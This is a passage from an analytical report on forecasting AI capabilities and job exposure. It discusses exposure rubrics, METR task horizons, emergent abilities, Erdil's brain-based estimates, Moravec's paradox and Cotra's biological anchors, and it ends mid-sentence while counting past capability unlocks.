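The rubric itself gives a more basic reason not to read such differences as progress. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, point out that Eloundou and colleagues wrote into their rubric what language models could do at the time, such as summarising medium-length documents, and what they couldn't, such as repairing equipment. A newer model that follows the rubric faithfully is therefore still rating the AI of early 2023. Yin and colleagues warn that running the old rubric on a new model does not by itself bring the old scores up to date.

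Henseke and colleagues come closest to testing whether newer raters give higher exposure ratings. They wrote their own rubric and gave it to models released between 2024 and 2026. Each model rated 44 work activities in 25 groups of occupations, and the researchers weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs. On a scale from 0 to 1, average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29 over three generations of Google's models. With OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35.

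*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best models improved a great deal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results over roughly the same years. The newer models are probably stricter raters, since Google's ratings, taken literally, would mean that AI became less useful as it improved.

The two studies agree that levels are unreliable but disagree about rankings. Northwestern University reports that the rankings in the study by Yin and colleagues barely correlate with each other, whereas Henseke and colleagues found correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The difference may come from the question. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities. When they instead had a model choose a single category, as Eloundou and colleagues did, its answers agreed much less with its own earlier ratings. The wording of the task may also matter, since Henseke and colleagues used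 broad activities and Yin and colleagues used detailed job descriptions.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a clearer question helps. It measures exposure through reinforcement learning, and any task that fails an initial yes-or-no test scores zero. Three models gave a zero to almost the same share of tasks, between 42.8% and 43.9%. They differed more on the tasks that passed, where two models gave average scores of about 52 and the third gave nearly 60.

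These disagreements directly affect output estimates. If Acemoglu used a rater that marked three times as much work as exposed, his estimated productivity gain would triple.

#### A simulated worker

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to replace the rater's one-line verdict with an itemised estimate. In their tests, called EconEvals, a language model plays a worker with a particular job, employer and amount of experience. It divides a task into steps and estimates how long each one takes. It then reads a request that such a worker might send to a chatbot, along with an answer a language model actually gave, and estimates how much time the answer would save on each step. In one example, the model estimates that a programmer would save 25 of the 45 minutes needed to write the core of an algorithm, but only 8 minutes of a 25-minute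 review meeting. The researchers add up the savings, run the simulation three times and take the median.

They also scored the same tasks with a conventional rubric updated for current models. They counted a task as exposed if AI would save at least a quarter of the time it takes. At least half of the tasks were exposed in 68.7% of occupations with the rubric, compared with 46.6% with the simulation. Taking restaurant reservations shows how the gap arises. The rubric gave a time saving of 80% to 100%, as if the whole job happened on a computer. In the simulation, someone still had to phone the people on the waiting list, which a chatbot with no connection to the booking system couldn't do, so the saving was below 25%.

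For chatbots, the lower figure is easier to believe, though it comes from a language model's simulation of a worker rather than from timing a real one. The simulation also leaves out AI that can operate the booking system itself. Physical work was the most common obstacle, but privacy rules and companies' closed computer systems also held back many tasks, and a firm could remove some of those obstacles without a better model.

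#### How much of the change comes from better models

The 46.6% is not directly comparable with the 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, so the two figures don't show that exposure more than doubled in three years. The 2023 estimate is a share of workers, and it counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, even with software that developers had yet to build. The newer figure is a share of occupations and covers only chatbots, but a task needs a time saving of only a quarter to count.

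Changing the time threshold alone could produce a jump of this size. When Henseke and colleagues raised theirs from a quarter to a half and changed nothing else, the share of highly exposed jobs fell from 29% to 4%, although the order of the jobs hardly changed. When Wan and colleagues switched from a rubric to a simulation, their result changed by 22 percentage points, with the same tasks and no new generation of AI in between. Method alone can therefore account for differences as large as the apparent growth since 2023, and these figures don't show how much of that growth came from better models.

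Rankings give a slightly firmer answer. Wan and colleagues used an updated rubric from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who rewrote the instructions of Eloundou and colleagues to describe current models. Scores from the original and updated rubrics share about 76% of their variation. Three years of progress and the new instructions together account for at most the remaining quarter, and some of that is probably noise.

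One apparent change in the ranking bears on Erdil's argument. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs relying on science and critical thinking were less exposed. Erdil expected science to become more exposed, because he thinks people are less efficient at scientific reasoning than at seeing and moving. In the scores by Wan and colleagues, exposure rises with the importance of both skills, strongly for critical thinking and weakly for science. The result could have reversed without any change in what AI can do, because the two studies used different calculations. Eloundou and colleagues estimated the effect of each skill with the others held constant, whereas Wan and colleagues correlated each skill with exposure separately. Jobs that need critical thinking usually involve a lot of reading and writing as well, so its correlation with exposure may partly reflect those skills.

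A better test would keep the tasks, rater and threshold the same and change only the AI that the rater considers. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee that partly does this by scoring occupations at five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to agents that act on their own. The raters can still score only the tasks on their list. The US database behind most of these measures has had twelve updates since 2023, which added some tasks and dropped others. Scores from 2023 leave out any work that people have started doing since.

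## Whether new abilities arrive suddenly or gradually

Forecasters can extrapolate success at a task if it climbs steadily from a low level, but not if it stays at zero for years and then rises sharply. Erdil expects many sudden gains of this kind over the next decade, which is one of his main reasons for distrusting extrapolation. In an example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone who looked at AI test scores in 2013 might have estimated speech recognition scores for 2015 quite well, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

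### How a steady gain can look like a jump

If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9<sup>50</sup>). If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts.

Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year. Its chance of finishing the task starts at about 1 in 70,000 and rises to 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53% over the next four years. A researcher who counts only finished tasks would see almost no success until the second year and then a rapid rise, even though the error rate per step improved steadily.

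In most real tasks, though, a worker can notice a mistake and fix it, so a model can also improve by getting better at repairing its mistakes. If it still gets only 90% of steps right at first but learns to repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99% per step, and it goes from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

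### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on these problems, and scores rose sharply only in versions trained with about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or more.

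Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for a sum with four of its five digits right. When they instead measured how much of the answer was wrong, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. By choosing a strict enough rule, they produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks too.

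"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" and "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" disagree less than their titles suggest. In the first, Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-answer scoring can hide gradual gains, although they doubted that this explained every case. An accountant can't use a sum with four of its five digits right, so the jump is real for the user even if the model improved smoothly. The question matters more to forecasters, because if the underlying improvement is smooth, someone who finds the right measure can see the ability coming.

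Later research suggests that new abilities can be predicted only in some cases and only a short way ahead. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in pre-training. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so harsh scoring can't fully explain sudden jumps in ability. In the same year Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that their scores then rose above chance earlier. In some cases this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. If training compute grows sixfold a year, as Merali reported, a fourfold increase takes about nine months.

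### METR's task horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. Its 228 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model connected to tools for writing and running code, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people need. The task horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the agent's chance of success is 50%.

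A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's timings come from people who are new to each project, so an employee who knew the code well could often do the same task much faster.

The earlier estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figures for the two newest models are also METR's, as reported in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR published the estimates in the first three rows before it corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026.

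| Model | Released | Task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

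In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These estimates depend on which tasks METR uses as well as on the models. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of task length fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same.

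METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours, according to Metavert. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, and it estimated the rest. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its horizon could be almost any length above theirs, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. METR (2026) had already called the set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

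In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

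Even if the horizon grows smoothly, success on a particular task can rise quickly. On METR's earlier set, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%, according to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. Success on a task therefore rises from 50% to 80% when the horizon grows slightly more than fivefold. The success curve is symmetrical around 50%, so going from 20% to 80% takes nearly five doublings. That is about 21 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and 14 months if it doubles every 89. A firm that tests AI on the task every two years could see it go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding between tests.

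### What workers think of AI's answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines whether this pattern holds for ordinary office work. It describes two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, then move on to the next band. In a rising tide, they get better at short and long tasks at the same time. MIT FutureTech announced the first results in April in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), and the figures here come from the July revision.

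The researchers started with the US database of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into short scenarios that contained all the necessary information, and 41 language models wrote answers for about 12,000 scenarios based on 6,648 tasks. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

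Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with a slope of −0.27, which means that a task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. In roughly half of the job families, they found no statistically significant link between task length and success.

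Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Bigger models did better than smaller ones of the same age mostly on short tasks, so the improvement across all task lengths seems to have come more from newer training methods or data than from size.

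METR's measure, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months. This measure can make progress look extremely fast, because when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, even a tiny improvement in success greatly increases the length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, a task would take nearly eight years to go from 20% to 80% success, compared with one or two years on METR's curve.

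If the trend continues, by 2030 the models would produce acceptable answers to most tasks in the sample 88% to 97% of the time. They would match or exceed the work of an average employee 85% to 96% of the time. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power so fast. But the projection extends little more than a year of data over almost five years, and the newest model dates from August 2025, so later progress could also have been faster than the trend. Even at 97%, about one answer in thirty would need more work, and people would have to check the answers to find it.

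### Why the two studies differ

Mertens and colleagues also analysed the data of Kwa and colleagues and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. They ruled out some simple explanations for the difference. METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed the slope to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would make the curve look flatter, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap.

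The researchers think the kind of task is a more likely reason. Steps in software often depend on each other, as in the 50-step example. One bug can stop the whole program, while a memo with a weak paragraph may still be good enough to send. A longer memo also doesn't have to involve a longer chain of steps, because the writer may spend more time on each part.

The study's format probably also flattened the curve. Each scenario was about 150 words long, and the models had to answer in 700 words or less, whether the task would take a person ten minutes or three days. The limit rarely cut an answer short, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. But if a three-day job can be described and completed in so few words, the scenario may leave out much of what can make the job difficult in an office, such as finding the right files, asking colleagues what they meant and discovering that the first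 plan doesn't work.

The grading also differs, and it isn't obvious whether human judgment or automatic tests give the models higher scores. A worker who reads a confident answer can miss a mistake that an automatic test would catch. But METR has found that its agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, because code can pass the tests and still be unfit to use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, helps to separate these explanations by estimating how often AI agents complete real tasks for the company's own researchers. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, doubling the task length lowered success by about 11 points, more than a tenfold increase did in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Success also improved much faster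 than in their study. Because the tasks came from real work, the steep curve is probably a feature of long technical work and not just of METR's tasks. However, OpenAI was measuring its own products, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Naam calculates from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80% success on real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's trend are more than thirty times as long. If messy work shortens every time horizon by the same factor, as Windows on Theory suspects, the trend still holds and real work is a few years behind. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case METR's doubling time can't be used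 for work outside its tests.

### Reasoning models as a sudden gain

Erdil's own example of a discontinuity is the improvement in mathematics that came with reasoning models. On the school exam, o1 scored 74%, while an older model had scored 12%. OpenAI published o1's result only four months after releasing the older model, so people outside the company saw a sudden jump.

Progress was probably more gradual inside OpenAI. An early version of o1 scored about 45% on the same exam, and OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising steadily as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning and gave the model more time to think. An OpenAI researcher could have extrapolated the result from those charts, but an economist who followed published scores could not have predicted it, nor could anyone who relied on the size of the training run. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far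 faster than our annual report can track*, note that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. For example, the best score on advanced multiple-choice science questions rose from about 75% to 85% in less than a year.

METR's measure seems to show the same jump, from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, to 40 minutes for o1, but it may exaggerate the change. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of o1's lead over GPT-4o is in the range below 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes.

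A broader measure suggests that progress has sped up rather than made a single leap. Most tests are useful for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, and reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At that rate, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's own recent estimates.

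April 2024 was five months before OpenAI announced o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation if that date is exact. But estimates of when a trend changed are seldom exact, and the pattern across subjects fits reasoning models well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems that models solve without outside tools, but that test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change.

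The pace may have changed again since then. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can do little to verify the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

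Reasoning models support Erdil's view that a new training method can make a published trend useless within months. They are weaker evidence that abilities can appear without earlier signs. The older model already solved about one problem in eight, so a forecaster in early 2024 had good reason to expect AI to learn school mathematics, though outsiders could not have worked out when.

### Tasks at which success is still zero

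Neither METR's original tasks nor the workers' ratings cover most of what AI cannot do at all. Mertens and colleagues excluded 37% of the tasks in the US database, many of them physical, because GPT-4 estimated that a language model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%. For the rest, they tested only what a model could do by writing text. METR chose technical tasks with a clear measure of success, so its trend applies to the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

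Even in METR's results, an average can hide complete failure on some tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none. Its time horizon of roughly two hours summarizes these mixed results and does not show when a model will solve any of the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that a model has no chance of success. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts will fail six times in a row more than half the time. In the 50-step example, where the success rate is 0.5%, a tester would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of seeing a success. For a computer program, a researcher can avoid this problem by scoring the individual steps, but for other work it may be unclear what the steps are or how to score them.

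In one such task, from METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. A count of zero doesn't indicate whether the next generation of models will produce several useful designs or whether that will take ten years.

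## Forecasting abilities that no system has yet

If AI systems always fail at a task, forecasters have no success rate to extrapolate. Erdil gives remote work and robotics as examples. Even with good tests of both, current systems would score so badly that a straight line through the results might put success decades or centuries away. He therefore prefers to start from the human brain, which can already do the work. He and Besiroglu have also counted how often AI gained a broad new ability in the past and asked how many more it needs.

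### What the brain shows to be possible

Erdil lists four things that should be enough to build a neural network for any mental task a person can do:

1. About 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to run it, which is roughly what the brain performs.
2. About 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train it. A person lives for about a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) seconds before the age of 30, and 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup>.
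3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which developers can find with much less than 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP of trial and error.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

The first figure comes from counting connections between nerve cells. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion of them and assumes that each does something like one arithmetic step whenever it fires. At 1 to 100 firings a second, the brain would perform 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, about as much as a single Nvidia H100 AI chip.

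The third condition comes from genetics. If each connection in the brain stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, so genes can't set the strength of every connection. They can specify the brain's general layout, some instincts and the rules by which it learns, and the brain has to learn the rest from experience. On this view, evolution was a search for a good learning algorithm. The size of the genome limits how long that algorithm can be, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much useful computation could have gone into the search. Erdil puts the limit on computation at 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP.

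He thinks developers already meet the other three conditions for most tasks. Training the largest models takes more computing power than a brain uses in thirty years, and they learn from far more text than anyone could read. If they still can't do everything people can, their learning algorithms must be worse than the brain's. However, he may overestimate how often the data condition is met. A month later he told Patel that many human skills lack good training data. For example, a plumber learns partly from how a joint feels just before it gives, and there are no recordings of millions of hours of that sensation.

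### From four conditions to a probability

Nobody knows how much searching it will take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the answer lies somewhere between the computing power that AI developers have used so far, which he puts at 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in total, and the limit of 10<sup>45</sup>. He gives every order of magnitude in that range the same probability. He also expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, or three orders of magnitude. If developers have used 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP so far, the chance of success by then is

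3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

If they have used only 10<sup>26</sup>, it is

3 / (45 − 26) ≈ 16%

Erdil halves the 20% because the model itself may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Halving the lower figure would leave 8%.

So the starting point hardly matters, though the upper end matters somewhat more. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, and Ahuja and Schmidt later lowered this to at most 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. With an upper end of 10<sup>41</sup>, Erdil's 20% becomes 27%.

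The assumption of equal probabilities matters most and has little evidence behind it. Researchers understand something about learning and can discard bad ideas without trying them, which evolution couldn't do. If this saves a lot of work, most of the probability belongs near the lower end, and the chance by 2030 is much higher. But evolution tested its designs in the real world, whereas developers may have to simulate that world or build robots to explore it, and the search could then exceed Erdil's limit.

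Erdil thinks the true chance is well above 10%, because developers have options that evolution lacked. They can make up for a poor learning algorithm with more training, and they can justify much more training per model because a trained model can be copied millions of times, while every child has to learn from scratch.

Erdil's figure is for 2030, halfway through his ten-year period. Extending it to 2035 adds little if growth in computing power slows after 2030, as he and Besiroglu expect. With four orders of magnitude instead of three, the formula gives 27%, or 13% after halving. His own estimate for the full automation of remote work by 2035 was about 30%, so he evidently gives a lot of weight to those extra options or to evidence outside the formula.

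The formula also covers only the arrival of AI that matches the brain in general, so forecasters can't use it to predict which abilities will come first.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of arrival

Erdil bases the order on an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that this was because sight and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had begun to evolve only recently.

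Erdil thinks a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for computers, because animals have communicated for a very long time and computers are much better at it. For the brain to have excellent algorithms for a skill, the skill must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction for as long as it has existed. Communicating well is of little use to an animal if the rest of its species communicates badly. Sight and movement meet both requirements, so the brain should be very good at them, while mathematics meets neither. AI should therefore catch up first at skills that evolution has done little to improve and for which developers can collect much more training data than a person sees in a lifetime.

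Erdil says this order surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it. Almost everyone can walk across a cluttered room, while some mathematicians achieve ten times as much as others, so walking seems easy and mathematics hard. He suggests, as a rough forecasting rule, that AI should learn a task sooner the further the best people are ahead of the average person with equal training.

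In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to make early progress on the abstract parts of mathematics and science, on software engineering, and on novels, music and digital art. He expected the same for large parts of senior management, though he thought people would keep the positions for social and legal reasons. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. In his theory, a job is harder to automate if it requires complex perception or movement. He doesn't think teaching or pharmacy work does, even though both are usually done in person.

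*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are either easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers pay little attention to these tasks. If they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, tasks that are hard for people will seem to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

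That is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox. It is weaker against Erdil's version, which ranks tasks by their evolutionary history and the available data. Erdil also rejects the idea that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. But he has no measurements of how strongly evolution favoured each skill, so much of his ranking relies on plausible stories about evolution.

In conversation with Erdil, Patel suggested that making and carrying out long-term plans is what separates people from other animals. If so, the skill evolved recently, and under the theory AI should learn it soon. Erdil answered that animals pursue long-term goals too, and that an AI with all the abilities of animals might already be close to general intelligence. If planning is that old, the theory implies that AI will learn it late. The two men couldn't agree on how old it is, which leaves the theory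 without a clear date for a skill that much office work depends on.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that people used to cite computer vision as a typical hard problem for machines, until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. This fits the order that Erdil's theory predicts, since computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. But the theory did not predict that a breakthrough in vision was near, and it can't predict whether one is near for robots either.

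The rapid recent progress in mathematics and programming fits Erdil's ranking well, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. The two explanations differ over management and walking. Management is a recent skill, but years may pass before anyone knows whether a decision was right. Walking is an ancient skill, but a robot can practise it millions of times in a simulator that scores each attempt. If robots learn to walk well long before AI can run a department, automatic checking will look like the better guide. That result would be weaker evidence against Erdil's ranking than it first appears, because he also expects a severe shortage of training data for management.

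### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the most detailed forecast based on the brain. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power that would take, so she estimated it using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI summarises her estimates, which assume the algorithms of 2020.

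| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP | 20% |
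| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six figures are much too low. "Horizon" here means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. (METR's task horizon measures something else.) In a customer service call it is a few minutes at most, whereas a company's strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. For the brain-sized networks, Cotra calculates roughly

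training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

She set the first term at about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought the networks of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. The second term, her largest source of uncertainty, could be anything from one second to several years.

Cotra also used the idea of horizons to forecast particular abilities. In July 2020 she thought networks with short horizons could speed up or take over more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, routine programming and looking up research papers. Early tools that completed lines of code already existed, but this was still a good description of what language models were doing three years later. Her list also included folding, painting and tying knots in factories, though Moravec's paradox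 was a reason to be more cautious about those tasks.

To estimate when a transformative model would arrive, Cotra projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on it and how quickly algorithms would improve. The result was an 8% chance of one before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

#### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first, and an error in either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

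Yudkowsky argues that the brain can't serve as the missing reference point because computers and brains work too differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI in the year engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to compare the two by their number of operations. He cites Moravec, who estimated the brain at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers were that fast by 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

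Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's method sets rough limits and was never meant to pick a year. He argued that if developers could afford a crude, expensive route to transformative AI by 2050, someone would probably have built it by then, by that route or a cheaper one. A completely new kind of AI would therefore mostly make the estimate too late. Karnofsky also defended Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020, which he thought looked good compared with the common view in 1988 that nothing of the kind was remotely close.

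This answer works only if the crude approach can make progress. Yudkowsky suspected that it couldn't, and that scaling up the GPT design of the time would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved enormously, which favours Karnofsky's view, but scaling alone may not explain the improvement because developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning.

#### What went wrong with the date

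By 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI well before 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecast with newer data to examine why her forecast was off. Her anchors contributed little to the error. She expected "effective" compute, which takes better algorithms into account, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The newer figure is 10.7-fold, with computing power growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, mostly on the evidence of one paper about image recognition, and she acknowledged that she had spent less time on this number than on any other.

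The forecast date depends more on how fast training compute grows than on the brain-based estimate of how much is needed. GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> is about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Reaching it takes 21 years if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year. If the anchor is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only one or two years.

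Yudkowsky was therefore right about the weak point, since Cotra misjudged how fast knowledge would grow. But researchers can measure that rate and correct the estimate, which he had thought hopeless. Alexander adds that nothing since 2020 has amounted to the sort of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Still, Alexander is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, and nobody knows how much computing power a transformative model needs because nobody has built one yet.

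### Counting past unlocks

Besiroglu described the second method to Patel in April 2025. He said AI had gone through perhaps three big unlocks in about ten years: mastery of complex games such as Go and Dota, then fluent language, then abstract reasoning, along with programming and perhaps mathematics. That is about one unlock every three years. Over the same period, the computing power for the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or about three orders of magnitude per unlock.

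The two rates give very different forecasts. By the calendar, ten more years should bring

10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

unlocks. But Besiroglu thought that computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before it became extremely hard to add more. That gives

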